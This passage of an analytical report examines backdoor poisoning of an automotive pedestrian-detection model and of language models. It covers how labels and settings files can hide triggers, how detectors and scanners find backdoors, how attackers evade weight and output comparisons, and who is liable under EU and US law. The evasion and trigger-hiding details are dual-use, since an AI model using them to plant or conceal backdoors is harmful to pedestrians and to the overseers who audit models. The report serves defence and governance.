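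The software company also has the last chance to discard suspicious labels before a model learns from them, but this is only a partial remedy. When Dey and Islam deleted suspicious labels and retrained, the backdoor disappeared for one of the four pairs of classes they tested, but about a quarter of the attack remained for the other three.

### Integration

The model that the Tier 1 receives is only one part of the braking system. Other code prepares the camera image, discards low-confidence detections, and turns the rest into a request to brake. Settings files contain values for that code, such as the minimum confidence for keeping a detection.

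Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) show in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that files like these can hide behaviour even when the model is untouched. They tested 15 language and vision-language models, each with a script that formats its answers and a settings file that the script reads. They hid one part of a condition in the script and the other in the settings file. When the two parts matched, the script changed the answer after the model had produced it, so a signature on the weights would have remained valid. Checking how the two files worked together was much more likely to reveal the change than checking either file alone.

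This isn't strictly poisoning, because nobody has tampered with the training data or the model, but the result for the pedestrian could be the same. A hidden condition in the Tier 1's code could discard certain detections, and every check on the labels and weights would still pass. However, Arif and colleagues changed text on a screen and did not test a vehicle.

Part of the duty to prevent hidden behaviour therefore belongs to the Tier 1, and to the carmaker if it adjusts the settings for each vehicle. The Tier 1 should sign the weights, code and settings as one package, require two people to approve any change, and configure the camera unit to load only that package. If the Tier 1 compresses the model to fit the camera's chip, the software company's signature will no longer match, so the Tier 1 has to check the original before compressing it and sign the compressed version itself.

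This step fits the two standards better than the other steps do. The code and settings are conventional software inside the vehicle, so the DIA and CIA between the carmaker and the Tier 1 should already cover them.

### From language models to perception models

The figure of 250 documents does not apply to driving systems. Souly and colleagues planted a simple behaviour in models that learn from raw text, and their attacker wrote every word of the poisoned documents. A pedestrian detector learns from labelled pictures, and the intruder at the annotation contractor can't create new pictures.

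The number of poisoned examples probably matters as well as their share. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) attacked models that match pictures with captions, and varied the size of the dataset while keeping the poisoned share the same. Success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned examples, then levelled off. This supports the idea that an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, but it doesn't show that this number stays the same for larger models.

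Poisoning a small share of the training data also fails in some cases. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three standard attacks on a model that answers questions about pictures succeeded between 37.1% and 98.8% of the time when 10% of the training examples were poisoned. At 0.1%, none succeeded. Attacks in the driving experiments mostly needed between 0.5% and 5%. Those figures are shares of a particular dataset, and they don't show whether an attacker would have to alter ten times as many frames in a dataset ten times larger, so a carmaker should not assume that a larger dataset is harder to poison.

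The evidence on further training is mixed even for language models. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite for comments planted in public discussions. After training on clean instruction data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the poison's effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. That poison gave the models a general preference for one name over another. Later training may weaken a general preference more easily than a backdoor, because clean examples rarely contain the trigger and so do little to change the model's response to it.

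The results on Swedish signs remain the most direct evidence for perception models, but they come from a network that is now nine years old. The software company should not rely on its own training to remove poisoning from the weights it downloads.

### Known cases

There is no publicly known case of a poisoned model in a production vehicle. The driving experiments used public datasets and research models, and in most of them the researchers added the trigger to the images or lidar scans digitally.

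A junior employee can have enough access to disrupt a model's training. In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research project's models. It said its commercial models were unaffected, and it did not report a backdoor.

Attackers have also compromised suppliers of the software that engineers use for training. Arif and colleagues cite a 2022 incident involving PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training models. A compromised component that PyTorch depended on could steal the keys engineers use to log in to other computers. Nobody reported altered models, but an intruder could use stolen keys to reach training data or weights. Arif and colleagues also cite SolarWinds and xz-utils, two cases in which attackers tampered with conventional software that many organisations relied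 on.

The lack of a known vehicle case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a triggered failure would look like an ordinary camera mistake. Even an investigator who found the trigger might be unable to prove tampering without the contractor's edit history. Reese and colleagues report that models often develop similar weaknesses without tampering, by learning false shortcuts from their training data, such as predicting grass wherever there is a cow.

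## Which supplier can detect poisoning?

Each way of detecting poisoning requires evidence that only some of the companies hold. The software company has the best chance of detecting the umbrella attack, but it normally lacks the annotation contractor's edit history, and it has no data from cars on the road.

| Evidence | Who holds it in the braking example | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Original footage | Dataset vendor, with copies at the software company and the contractor | Pedestrians without a box, recordings edited after the drive |
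| Edit history of the labels | Annotation contractor | Who deleted a box, and when |
| Training data behind the pretrained weights | Open project, if it kept them | Poisoning before publication |
| Pretrained weights | Anyone who downloads them | What fine-tuning changed |
| Finished weights | Software company, and the Tier 1 if it can read the delivered file | Unusual patterns in the model |
| A collection of similar models known to be clean or poisoned | Probably nobody | How poisoned models differ from clean ones |
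| Recordings from cars in use | Carmaker | Failures that keep involving the same object |

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) likewise distinguishes detection methods by what the tester has. Methods that clean a dataset need the poisoned data itself. Detectors that learn to recognise bad weights need many models already marked as clean or poisoned. To reconstruct a trigger, the tester must know which wrong answer the attacker wants or try all the possible ones. That last requirement is easy to meet for a braking system, because everyone involved knows that a missed pedestrian is the failure to look for.

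### Evidence that confidentiality keeps apart

The software company may protect its intellectual property by giving the Tier 1 the perception model in encrypted or compiled form. The Tier 1 can then run the model on images and check the outputs, but it can't analyse the weights. The software company can analyse them, but if the attacker is one of its engineers, the Tier 1 is relying on that engineer's colleagues to find the backdoor and report it.

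It can also be hard for the carmaker to pass evidence back to the software company. Suppose the camera systems in three cars each fail to detect a pedestrian with a yellow umbrella. The carmaker has the recordings, but they show faces and number plates, and its agreements may restrict who else can see them. The software company could compare the three failures with its training labels, but it might receive only a report of an undetected pedestrian, without the picture that shows the umbrella.

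The carmaker could collect such recordings without waiting for a collision by having cars store a few frames whenever the radar detects something in the road that the camera model does not. Most of these disagreements would have innocent causes, such as a metal drain cover, and an attacker would choose a trigger that seldom appears. But if the stored frames showed umbrellas unusually often, the software company would know which labels to check.

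The companies could solve part of the problem by sharing test results instead of the evidence itself. The Tier 1 could choose a test, have the software company run it on the weights, and receive only the result. An independent laboratory could test the footage and the edit history in the same way. This protects everyone's secrets, although the Tier 1 still needs some assurance that the tested model is the one going into the car. A strict confidentiality level could also keep the result from the carmaker.

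### What a random inspection can find

Customers often check a large delivery by inspecting a sample. Suppose the contractor delivers one million labelled images, an intruder has altered 100 of them, and the software company inspects 10,000 at random. Each altered image has a 1% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample misses all 100 is about 0.99^100, or 37%, so the chance that it includes at least one is about 63%.

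Reviewers can detect the attack only if they recognise an altered image in their sample. If they sample 1% of the images and recognise one in ten of the altered ones they see, each altered image has a 0.1% chance of being sampled and recognised. With 100 altered images, the chance of detecting the attack is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

| Altered images that reviewers recognise | Chance of detection with 10,000 inspected | Number to inspect for a 95% chance |
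|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | About 29,500 |
| One in ten | 9.5% | About 295,000 |
| Almost none, because the labels look correct | Near zero | No realistic number |

The one-in-ten rate is an assumption, and the real rate depends on the attack. A careful reviewer should notice a pedestrian without a box, but would probably record it as a careless mistake and move on. Other attacks leave no labeling error to find. Parsons and Li kept the correct "car" label on every altered lidar scan, and Reese and colleagues describe "clean-label" attacks on image classifiers, in which no individual training example looks suspicious.

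The software company could measure its reviewers' recognition rate by secretly deleting some boxes, counting how many deletions the reviewers report as possible tampering, and then restoring the boxes. Counting all reports would measure how often reviewers find mistakes, and that rate is usually much higher.

A hundred images in a million is also a very small attack. Zhao and colleagues had to alter more than 0.9% of their photographs to make an umbrella work as a trigger. If this attack needed the same share, the intruder would have to alter over 9,000 images, and a sample of 10,000 would contain about 90 of them. Reviewers would almost certainly see several. But if honest workers make a mistake in 1% of images, the sample would also contain about 100 ordinary errors, and a report that only counted errors would make the contractor look somewhat careless.

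The reviewers could tell the two apart by writing down what each missing box should have contained. If 90 missing boxes were all around people with umbrellas, the pattern would be immediately obvious from these notes but not from a total. This takes little effort and requires no new evidence, so it is probably the best improvement to an ordinary quality check.

Random sampling is also a poor way to search when better information is available. The software company could run a pedestrian detector from another source over all one million images and review every detected person who has no box. If it had the contractor's edit history, it could check the boxes that somebody deleted after approval. Neither search depends on happening to sample a poisoned image, but both would miss an attack with correct labels, and the outside detector might have its own backdoor.

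### The TrojAI tests of finished models

A customer that receives only a finished model has to search the model itself for backdoors. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, set up the TrojAI programme for this situation and largely excluded the search for poisoned training data.

Research teams wrote detectors, programs that examine a model and estimate how likely it is to contain a backdoor. The teams developed these detectors on published sets of clean and poisoned models, then sent them to NIST, which ran them on models the teams had never seen. From 2020 to 2024, the tests moved from image classifiers to object detectors, game-playing agents, malware filters and large language models.

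Reese and colleagues give most results as an AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

Most of the successful detectors used either weight analysis or trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights and doesn't need to run the model. Trigger inversion runs the model repeatedly while searching for a small change to the input that produces the attacker's answer. The table compares one weight-analysis method with the best trigger-inversion result in three rounds.

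| Models tested | Weight analysis (AUC) | Trigger inversion (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Street-sign classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, mid-2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

Object detectors are the closest match to the braking system's perception model. The weight analysis went from excellent to useless on them in a little over half a year. The later round included three model designs instead of two. Another team, whose weight-based method also failed in that round, suggested that the triggers may have been too varied to change the weights in a consistent way.

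A detector with an AUC of 0.93 would still be hard to use for deciding whether to accept a delivery. In the street-sign set, half of the 288 models used to train the detectors were poisoned, whereas poisoned models are presumably rare among real suppliers. If one model in 1,000 were poisoned, and a detector caught 90% of poisoned models but also flagged 10% of clean ones, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. The Tier 1 could use an alarm as a reason to ask for the training data, but hardly to accuse its supplier.

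#### When the detectors failed

Detectors often worked only on the kind of model they were built for. NIST took detectors from three rounds of image classification and ran each on the models from the other two. Many did much worse there, although one team's detectors worked on a wider range of models with each round. Detectors were also very sensitive to how the attacker had trained the model, including the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) similarly reports that detectors that did well on standard benchmarks failed when the attacker trained the backdoor more or less intensively than usual.

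Unreliable backdoors can also be harder to find. Four detectors had perfect scores on language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time, but on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst result was about as good as guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, the typical loss was less than 0.05. This matters for braking because a backdoor that hides only one in three pedestrians with umbrellas would still be very dangerous.

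Trigger inversion works best on a small trigger that always looks much the same, such as the yellow patch in the stop-sign demonstration. An umbrella trigger's appearance changes with the angle and the light, so an inversion program may never produce anything like it. Detectors also flag accidental weaknesses in clean models as backdoors.

Even a successful search may produce an unrecognisable picture. One method in the TrojAI report tries to make reconstructed triggers recognisable by passing them through an image generator. The researchers entered it in a 2024 competition with 16 planted triggers, where 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. 85% correctly identified a fork and 76% a doughnut, but only 3% identified an apple, which is worse than guessing. If the software company recovered a clear picture of an umbrella, it could search its footage for umbrellas and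 find the missing boxes, but a blurred picture would give it little to search for.

#### What the programme recommends

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team or certification body to test models before using them in critical systems. A certification body shared across the car industry could build one collection of clean and poisoned models for weight analysis and use it for every supplier. Weight analysis needs many comparable models, and a software company that has trained a dozen versions of its pedestrian detector can't supply hundreds of them.

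The same body could run detectors from several research teams, since combinations from different teams outperformed those from a single team in the programme's experiments. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filtering of inputs during use, and monitoring for strange behaviour, because no single safeguard is sufficient. In the braking example, all the companies would have to work together to follow this advice, since the software company chooses the data and the carmaker monitors the cars.

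### Newer scanners for open weights

Since the programme ended, most new scanners have been for language models. They show what a tester can do with only the model files, which are roughly all the software company has when it downloads pretrained weights.

The best-known scanner comes from Microsoft. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned language models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner prompts a model with only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and generates 510 different continuations. It collects phrases that recur in these outputs, then tests each one as a possible trigger by measuring how it changes the model's internal processing and output. AI News reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

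The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic idea on a harder case, a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. Microsoft has not tried the scanner on models that process images as well as text. A pedestrian detector outputs boxes, so the scanner would have no text to collect.

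Other scanners read the weights without running the model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector on adapters, which are small add-on files that modify a language model. The detector classified every unseen test adapter correctly in three model families, but it first had to be trained on adapters already known to be clean or poisoned. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) needed no such examples and recovered part of the trigger from all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. In eight models trained with an added penalty, however, other words outranked the trigger in the final result, and Khilar does not fix this weakness.

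#### Comparing a model with its starting point

Unlike most testers, the software company knows which open weights it started from, so it can compare the finished model with them to see what its own training changed. In the mid-2022 object-detector round of TrojAI, subtracting a reference model's weights before the analysis raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested such comparisons on a language model with five kinds of backdoor. In 11 of 12 settings, the best method placed a word describing the hidden behaviour among its first ten results. The researchers knew which word to look for, but a real tester would have to pick it out of a long list. The researchers also trained comparison models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Some of these harmless models produced the same apparent evidence of a backdoor. A comparison can therefore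 show that a model has learned to notice umbrellas without showing that it does anything wrong when it sees one.

An attacker can prepare for the comparison. Training the model to behave like the original on ordinary inputs hid the backdoor from methods that compare outputs or internal activity. Rearranging the model's internal units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged, hid the backdoor from methods that compare weights. No single method withstood both techniques.

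For the braking system, the comparison could reveal a backdoor that came from the contractor's labels, because the software company's own training introduced it. The comparison would not help with a backdoor in the open project's weights, because both models would contain it and it would largely cancel out. To detect that one, the software company would need a clean reference from another source.

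#### Testing likely triggers one by one

A simpler method needs only permission to run the model. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 poisoned language models and assumed that the tester knew which bad behaviour to look for but had no training data and no clean reference. They added about 24,000 random words and word fragments to test prompts, one at a time, and ranked each by how often it caused that behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases, but the test was generous because the researchers had put the trigger on the list. More sophisticated programs that searched for a trigger without a list never found it.

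The Tier 1 could run a similar test with pictures, inserting umbrellas, hats, bags and signs of different colours into scenes with pedestrians and recording which ones make the model miss people. It would need neither the weights nor the labels, so confidentiality would not prevent the test. Street scenes contain a limited range of ordinary objects, but the test could still omit a rare combination.

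The Tier 1 would also have to compare the results with the model's normal error rate. In one of Hughes and colleagues' models, 97% of the random candidate triggers caused the bad behaviour, so the real trigger's high score was not evidence of poisoning. Similarly, a pedestrian detector that often misses people behind large objects would often miss people behind umbrellas even if nobody had poisoned it. Testing with a small umbrella that covers nobody's body would help to distinguish a planted weakness from an ordinary one.

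No test can prove that a model has no backdoor, so the Tier 1's acceptance of a model cannot show that it was clean.

### Signatures, hashes and bills of materials

Records can show where a model came from, but checking how it behaves requires tests. A hash works like the checksums on model download pages. If anyone changes even one label, the hash of the label file will almost certainly change. A digital signature ties that hash to the holder of a secret key, so the recipient can check who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since.

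Neither shows whether the file was harmless when its owner signed it. If the intruder deletes the boxes before the contractor signs the labels, the poisoned labels will carry a valid signature.

Signatures still help an investigator narrow down where the tampering happened. Suppose the software company discovers the missing boxes two years later.

| What the investigator finds | Where the tampering probably happened |
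|---|---|
| The labels used for training match the contractor's signed delivery | At the contractor, before it signed |
| The labels used for training differ from the signed delivery | At the software company, before or during training |
| The labels are intact, but the model in the car differs from the signed release | At the Tier 1 or later |

These conclusions depend on the signing keys being secure, because an intruder who could sign as the contractor could replace the delivery and leave a valid signature. In the last case, the difference may also be harmless, for example if the Tier 1 compressed the model to fit the camera's chip. The investigator also needs someone to have kept the old files.

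The recipient has to check who signed, as well as whether the signature is valid. Hemingway (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Integrity*, describes a malicious page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that posed as an OpenAI release and delivered software that steals information from Windows computers. The page recorded 244,000 downloads before its removal. A signature under the impostor's own name would have been valid, so the software company needs a list of the publishers it trusts. It should also check the file before opening it. In August 2026 security researchers disclosed flaws in Diffusers, a popular library for image-generating models, that let a crafted model run code on the computer that loads it.

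For the braking system, an AI bill of materials could list the exact version of the open weights, the vendor's footage, the contractor's labels and the training software. It is mainly useful after someone discovers a problem. If the contractor reports that an intruder had access to its labelling tool in March, the carmaker can search its bills of materials for every model that used labels from that month. Without these records, the carmaker would have to ask each Tier 1, which would have to ask its own suppliers.

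A supplier can leave a subcontractor out of a bill of materials. A signature on the bill shows who made it and that it hasn't changed, but can't reveal the omission. Hemingway's inventory of parts that an attacker could tamper with includes pretrained models and fine-tuning datasets, and it lists label manipulation as a threat to those datasets. It has no separate entry for the labelling tool or the company that did the labelling, so a carmaker that adopted a general-purpose list like this would have to add both.

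The software company could sign its model and list what went into it using existing tools and formats. By the start of 2025, SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials, could both describe models and datasets. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that signs all the files of a model together. But in September 2026 Hemingway was still presenting the AI bill of materials as something for organisations to adopt, and SAE's work on how car companies should exchange bills of materials had not yet become part of ISO/SAE 21434. Until it does, the Tier 1 has to tell its suppliers which format to use and how far down the supply chain the list must go.

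## Who is liable when a poisoned model causes harm?

Suppose a car with the backdoored camera system fails to brake and hits a pedestrian carrying a yellow umbrella. The approval authority may ask whether the carmaker controlled the risks from its suppliers, the pedestrian will want compensation, and the companies will then dispute which of them should pay. An interface agreement affects each of these three matters differently.

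| Who makes the demand | Main EU rules | Who has to answer | Effect of an interface agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval authority | UN Regulation 155 | Carmaker | Evidence that the carmaker manages its suppliers |
| Injured pedestrian | Product Liability Directive | Carmaker, Tier 1 and software company | Cannot reduce the pedestrian's claim |
| Another company in the chain | Contracts and national law | Whichever company broke a duty to it | Can show what each company had agreed to do |

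### The carmaker's duty to approval authorities

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the cybersecurity conditions for approving a vehicle. Almost every new car sold in the EU has had to meet them since July 2024. The carmaker first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, meaning its company-wide processes for handling these risks. It then needs a separate approval for each type of vehicle.

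To get the certificate, the carmaker must show how it manages its dependence on contracted suppliers and service providers. Approval for a vehicle type requires it to identify and manage that type's supplier-related risks, and to collect and verify the necessary information through the supply chain. The authority must refuse approval if it does not receive enough information to judge the vehicle's security. Even when trade secrets are involved, the carmaker or the supplier must provide enough information for the checks, in confidence.

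An annex lists threats the carmaker must consider, but none of them mentions training data or labels. The closest is hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack", which describes a backdoored model well. The entry on software manipulated before an update would also fit if the poisoned model reached the car over the air. The entries on dishonest staff and intruders concern servers that support vehicles already on the road, so they don't cover the labelling tool. However, a carmaker could not rely on these omissions, because it must also assess "any other relevant risk".

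The regulation places all these duties on the vehicle manufacturer and has no procedure for transferring them to a supplier. The manufacturer holds the certificate, and the authority can withdraw it. A CIA can help convince the authority that someone is doing the work, but if the work was not done, the manufacturer has failed to manage a supplier's risk.

The Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, Italy's transport ministry, published its audit criteria in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022). It scores each requirement 2, 1 or 0, and a single 0 fails the whole audit. The ministry accepts supplier contracts as evidence, but treats the supplier requirement as unfulfilled if the relevant contracts contain no cybersecurity requirements. Besides these contracts, the carmaker also needs a deep understanding of its supply chain, including subcontractors, and must have considered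 capable attackers who subvert a supplier.

Under these criteria, the carmaker should know about the annotation contractor and the risk it brings. But the ministry also accepts, following the UN's interpretation document, that legally binding requirements are difficult to pass down beyond Tier 2 suppliers, and the contractor is one level below Tier 2. An auditor might therefore not object if no agreement obliges the contractor to protect the labels.

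India has a similar standard, with guidance that connects the regulation more directly to interface agreements. ICAT's *Interpretation manual for AIS 189* (2024), from an Indian vehicle-testing agency, names the CIA as an example of the contract that should clarify how a carmaker and its supplier divide responsibility. The manual also says agreements should cover how supplier liability is split. The carmaker must describe how it will respond to new threats after a supplier's contract has expired, which would matter if the labelling contract ended years before anyone found the backdoor. Even so, the manual treats the agreement as evidence of the carmaker's own compliance.

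*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that making one company answer for a whole supply chain makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control, because suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves. The paper proposes keeping the regulated company as the main responsible party but giving others duties according to their contribution, knowledge and control. Its evidence comes from online platforms, data protection, finance and the EU AI Act, but the argument applies well to a carmaker that has never heard of the labelling tool. However, the carmaker chooses the Tier 1 and can refuse to buy from it. It has a strong reason to use that power when an authority can stop the car's sale.

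### The pedestrian's claim under the new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. In May 2026, the EU corrected the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have left products first supplied on that day under neither law. The applicable law depends on when each individual car is first supplied, so two identical cars with the same backdoor can fall under different laws if the carmaker supplied one on 8 December and the other on 9 December.

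Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive can't by itself impose duties on a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, the pedestrian would have to rely on existing national law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

Under the directive, the carmaker is liable for harm from a defective car, including harm from a defective component that it built into the car, even if it did nothing wrong. The component's manufacturer is liable too, so the Tier 1 is liable for the braking system and the software company for the model. The pedestrian can claim the full amount from any of the three. If one of them is based outside the EU, the importer of its product and its authorised representative in the EU are also liable.

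The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover damage to the defective car itself or a company's purely financial losses, so the carmaker can't use it to recover the cost of a recall.

#### Proving that the car was defective

The pedestrian must prove that the car was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must also consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", such as an automatic braking system, failed to do so. The carmaker could argue that no braking system detects every pedestrian, and that one miss does not make a system defective.

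An ordinary person can hardly analyse a neural network, so the directive offers several kinds of help. Once the pedestrian has made a plausible case, the court can order the carmaker to disclose relevant evidence that it has at its disposal, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the car was defective in any of these situations:

- The carmaker fails to disclose that evidence.
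- The car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The car malfunctioned in an obvious way during normal use.

A further presumption applies to technically complex cases. If the pedestrian faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or its causal role, showing that it is likely is enough. The recitals in the adopted text of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which explain the binding articles, give machine learning as an example of such complexity and add that the injured person need not explain how the AI system works. The carmaker can contest all these presumptions.

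Interface agreements can matter indirectly under the rule on mandatory safety requirements. ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 are voluntary, so a missing agreement does not trigger the presumption by itself. But if its absence meant that the carmaker had failed to manage supplier risks under UN Regulation 155, the pedestrian could argue that the car broke a mandatory rule. The carmaker might answer that the regulation covers its processes rather than the car's safety, although the regulation also requires it to protect each vehicle type against the risks it identifies.

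Disclosure works less well further down the supply chain. The carmaker has to disclose only what it has, and the recitals leave disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit to national rules. A claimant could therefore be unable to get the annotation contractor's edit history. A carmaker could avoid having to disclose such records by not collecting them, but this would be risky because it would need the same records to rebut a presumption of defect.

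A recital would help other victims once somebody has traced the backdoor. Under it, a court should be able to treat a product with especially high safety expectations as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The recital's example is a life-sustaining medical device, but the reasoning also fits cars that run the same poisoned weights.

#### Defences and the intruder's part in the harm

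A component manufacturer can escape liability by proving that its customer's design or instructions caused the defect in the finished product. This defence is unlikely to help the software company in the umbrella case, because nobody instructed it to train on altered labels. It would have a better argument if the Tier 1 had supplied a labelled dataset and ordered the company to use it. It could also blame a design in which the car brakes only when camera and radar agree, but a court might find that the model was defective whatever the design. The pedestrian would lose little if the defence succeeded, since the carmaker would still be liable.

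All the companies could try the development risk defence. It applies if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect at the time of sale or while the manufacturer still controlled the product. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company actually knew.

The companies could cite the final report of the US programme on backdoors, which found that nobody can yet be sure they have removed a backdoor from a finished model. The pedestrian could answer that the missing boxes were discoverable, because anyone comparing the labels with the footage would have seen people without boxes. That answer is convincing for altered labels but less so for a backdoor in pretrained weights whose training data was never published, because there would be nothing to compare. The outcome may also depend on the country, since member states may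 keep existing rules that exclude this defence and, within limits, introduce new ones.

A carmaker's liability stays the same when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. A court can reduce that liability only if the injured person, or someone they are responsible for, was also at fault.

Under the directive, no contract or national law may limit or exclude a company's liability to the injured person. Even if the DIA assigned every labelling task to the software company, the pedestrian could still sue the carmaker for the full amount.

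The directive's time limits are a more serious obstacle. The pedestrian has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the car first went on the market. Ordinary software updates do not restart that period. A car can remain in use for over 20 years, so a rare trigger could first appear after this right has expired. The pedestrian would then have to sue under other national law, for instance by proving that a company was negligent.

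### Whether training data and labels are components

The annotation contractor is liable under the directive only if it made a component. The directive defines a component as any "tangible or intangible" item, raw material or related service that is integrated into or interconnected with a product. A related service is a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions.

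The broad definition favours the pedestrian. A training dataset is an intangible item, and the model could not recognise pedestrians without it. A component does not have to be a product in its own right, so the dataset could count as one even though the recitals state that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files. The recitals treat a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as part of the product, even though the directive does not apply to services as such. Another stated aim is that any manufacturer involved in production should be open to a claim if what it supplied was defective.

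The contractor's best reply is that its labelling service was not "integrated" into the car. The traffic data reaches the car while somebody is driving it, but the labels stay on the software company's servers, and the finished model does not contain them. The labelling service also ended before the car existed. If the contractor closed down, the brakes would keep working, so labelling is not a related service.

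The contractor has the better argument when it provides labelling as a service. A dataset is a harder case because a court could decide that its content becomes part of the model through training. The court would still have to distinguish the dataset from a textbook that taught an engineer to design brakes, and the recitals clearly exclude the content of books. For now, it is safer to assume that liability under the directive stops at the software company and does not extend to the contractor. This matters little to a pedestrian who can collect from the carmaker, but it matters a lot to a software company that wants to pass the loss on to its contractor.

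The open project is in a stronger position than the contractor because the directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the project, is liable for its defects. The software company would therefore be liable for a backdoor that came with the open weights. The company could still dispute whether the project's release was non-commercial, particularly if a business had published the weights to attract paying customers. It is also unclear whether weights count as open-source software when the project publishes neither the training data nor the training code.

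### How far the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act reach cars

Article 25 of the EU AI Act contains the closest thing in EU law to a compulsory interface agreement for AI. The provider of a high-risk AI system must sign a written agreement with a company that supplies tools, services, components or processes for that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Labelling would fit easily under "services", so the software company could not avoid this duty by arguing that labels are not a component. Most free and open-source suppliers are exempt.

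But Article 25 does not apply directly to cars. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, leaves vehicles to the EU's type-approval laws, and only a few of its articles apply to them. Those articles require the European Commission to take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. The technical requirements include data governance and, where appropriate, measures against data and model poisoning, but not the duty to sign a written agreement, which is in a different part of the Act. Future vehicle rules could therefore require protection against poisoning without requiring carmakers and data companies to agree who provides it.

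In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules. A delay would not by itself affect cars, because they are excluded from those rules regardless of the start date.

The Cyber Resilience Act, a European Union (2024) regulation on the security of hardware and software products, excludes products that fall under the EU's vehicle safety regulation, so a perception model made specifically for cars is probably excluded. The Act could still apply to general-purpose products that the suppliers use, such as a labelling program that the contractor buys and installs on its computers. The program's maker would then have to deal with its security flaws. Most duties under the Act start in December 2027. A tool that exists only as a website is harder to bring under the Act, because remote processing is covered only when a product needs it to perform one of its functions.

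On any natural reading, the Act does not cover the labels themselves, because it defines a component as software or hardware, and software as computer code. The Product Liability Directive defines a component much more broadly, to include "any item, whether tangible or intangible", so a company that checks only one of these laws could easily misjudge the other.

### The position in the United States

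UN Regulation 155 does not apply in the US, where carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. If a carmaker finds a safety defect, it has to notify the owners and repair the cars for free, even if a supplier caused it.

State law mostly governs compensation. Courts commonly distinguish between a manufacturing defect, where a product departs from its intended design, and a design defect, where the design itself is unreasonably dangerous. A manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect no matter how careful it was. For a design defect, the injured person often has to show that a reasonable safer design existed.

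The pedestrian would argue that the umbrella backdoor is a manufacturing defect, because nobody at the carmaker intended the camera to ignore people with umbrellas. The carmaker would answer that every car contains exactly the software it released, so any fault must be in the design. The pedestrian's argument seems better, since the design called for a camera that detects pedestrians, but there is little case law on trained models.

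A component supplier is generally liable if its component was itself defective, so the pedestrian could also sue the Tier 1 and probably the software company. The contractor sold a service, so the pedestrian would normally have to prove that the contractor was negligent. The companies could also argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. That argument is weaker if the crime was foreseeable, and such crimes become easier to foresee each year as more research on label poisoning is published.

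Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, examines recent US lawsuits over AI and finds that courts are holding companies responsible on several legal grounds, including product liability. One decision treated an entire chatbot as a product. This would help the pedestrian more against the software company than against the carmaker, since a car is already clearly a product. Hilbert proposes dividing liability according to how specific each participant's intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was, but says that dividing it among many contributors to one system remains an unsolved problem. Poisoning makes this division even harder because the person with the most specific intention is the attacker, who may be impossible to find or unable to pay.

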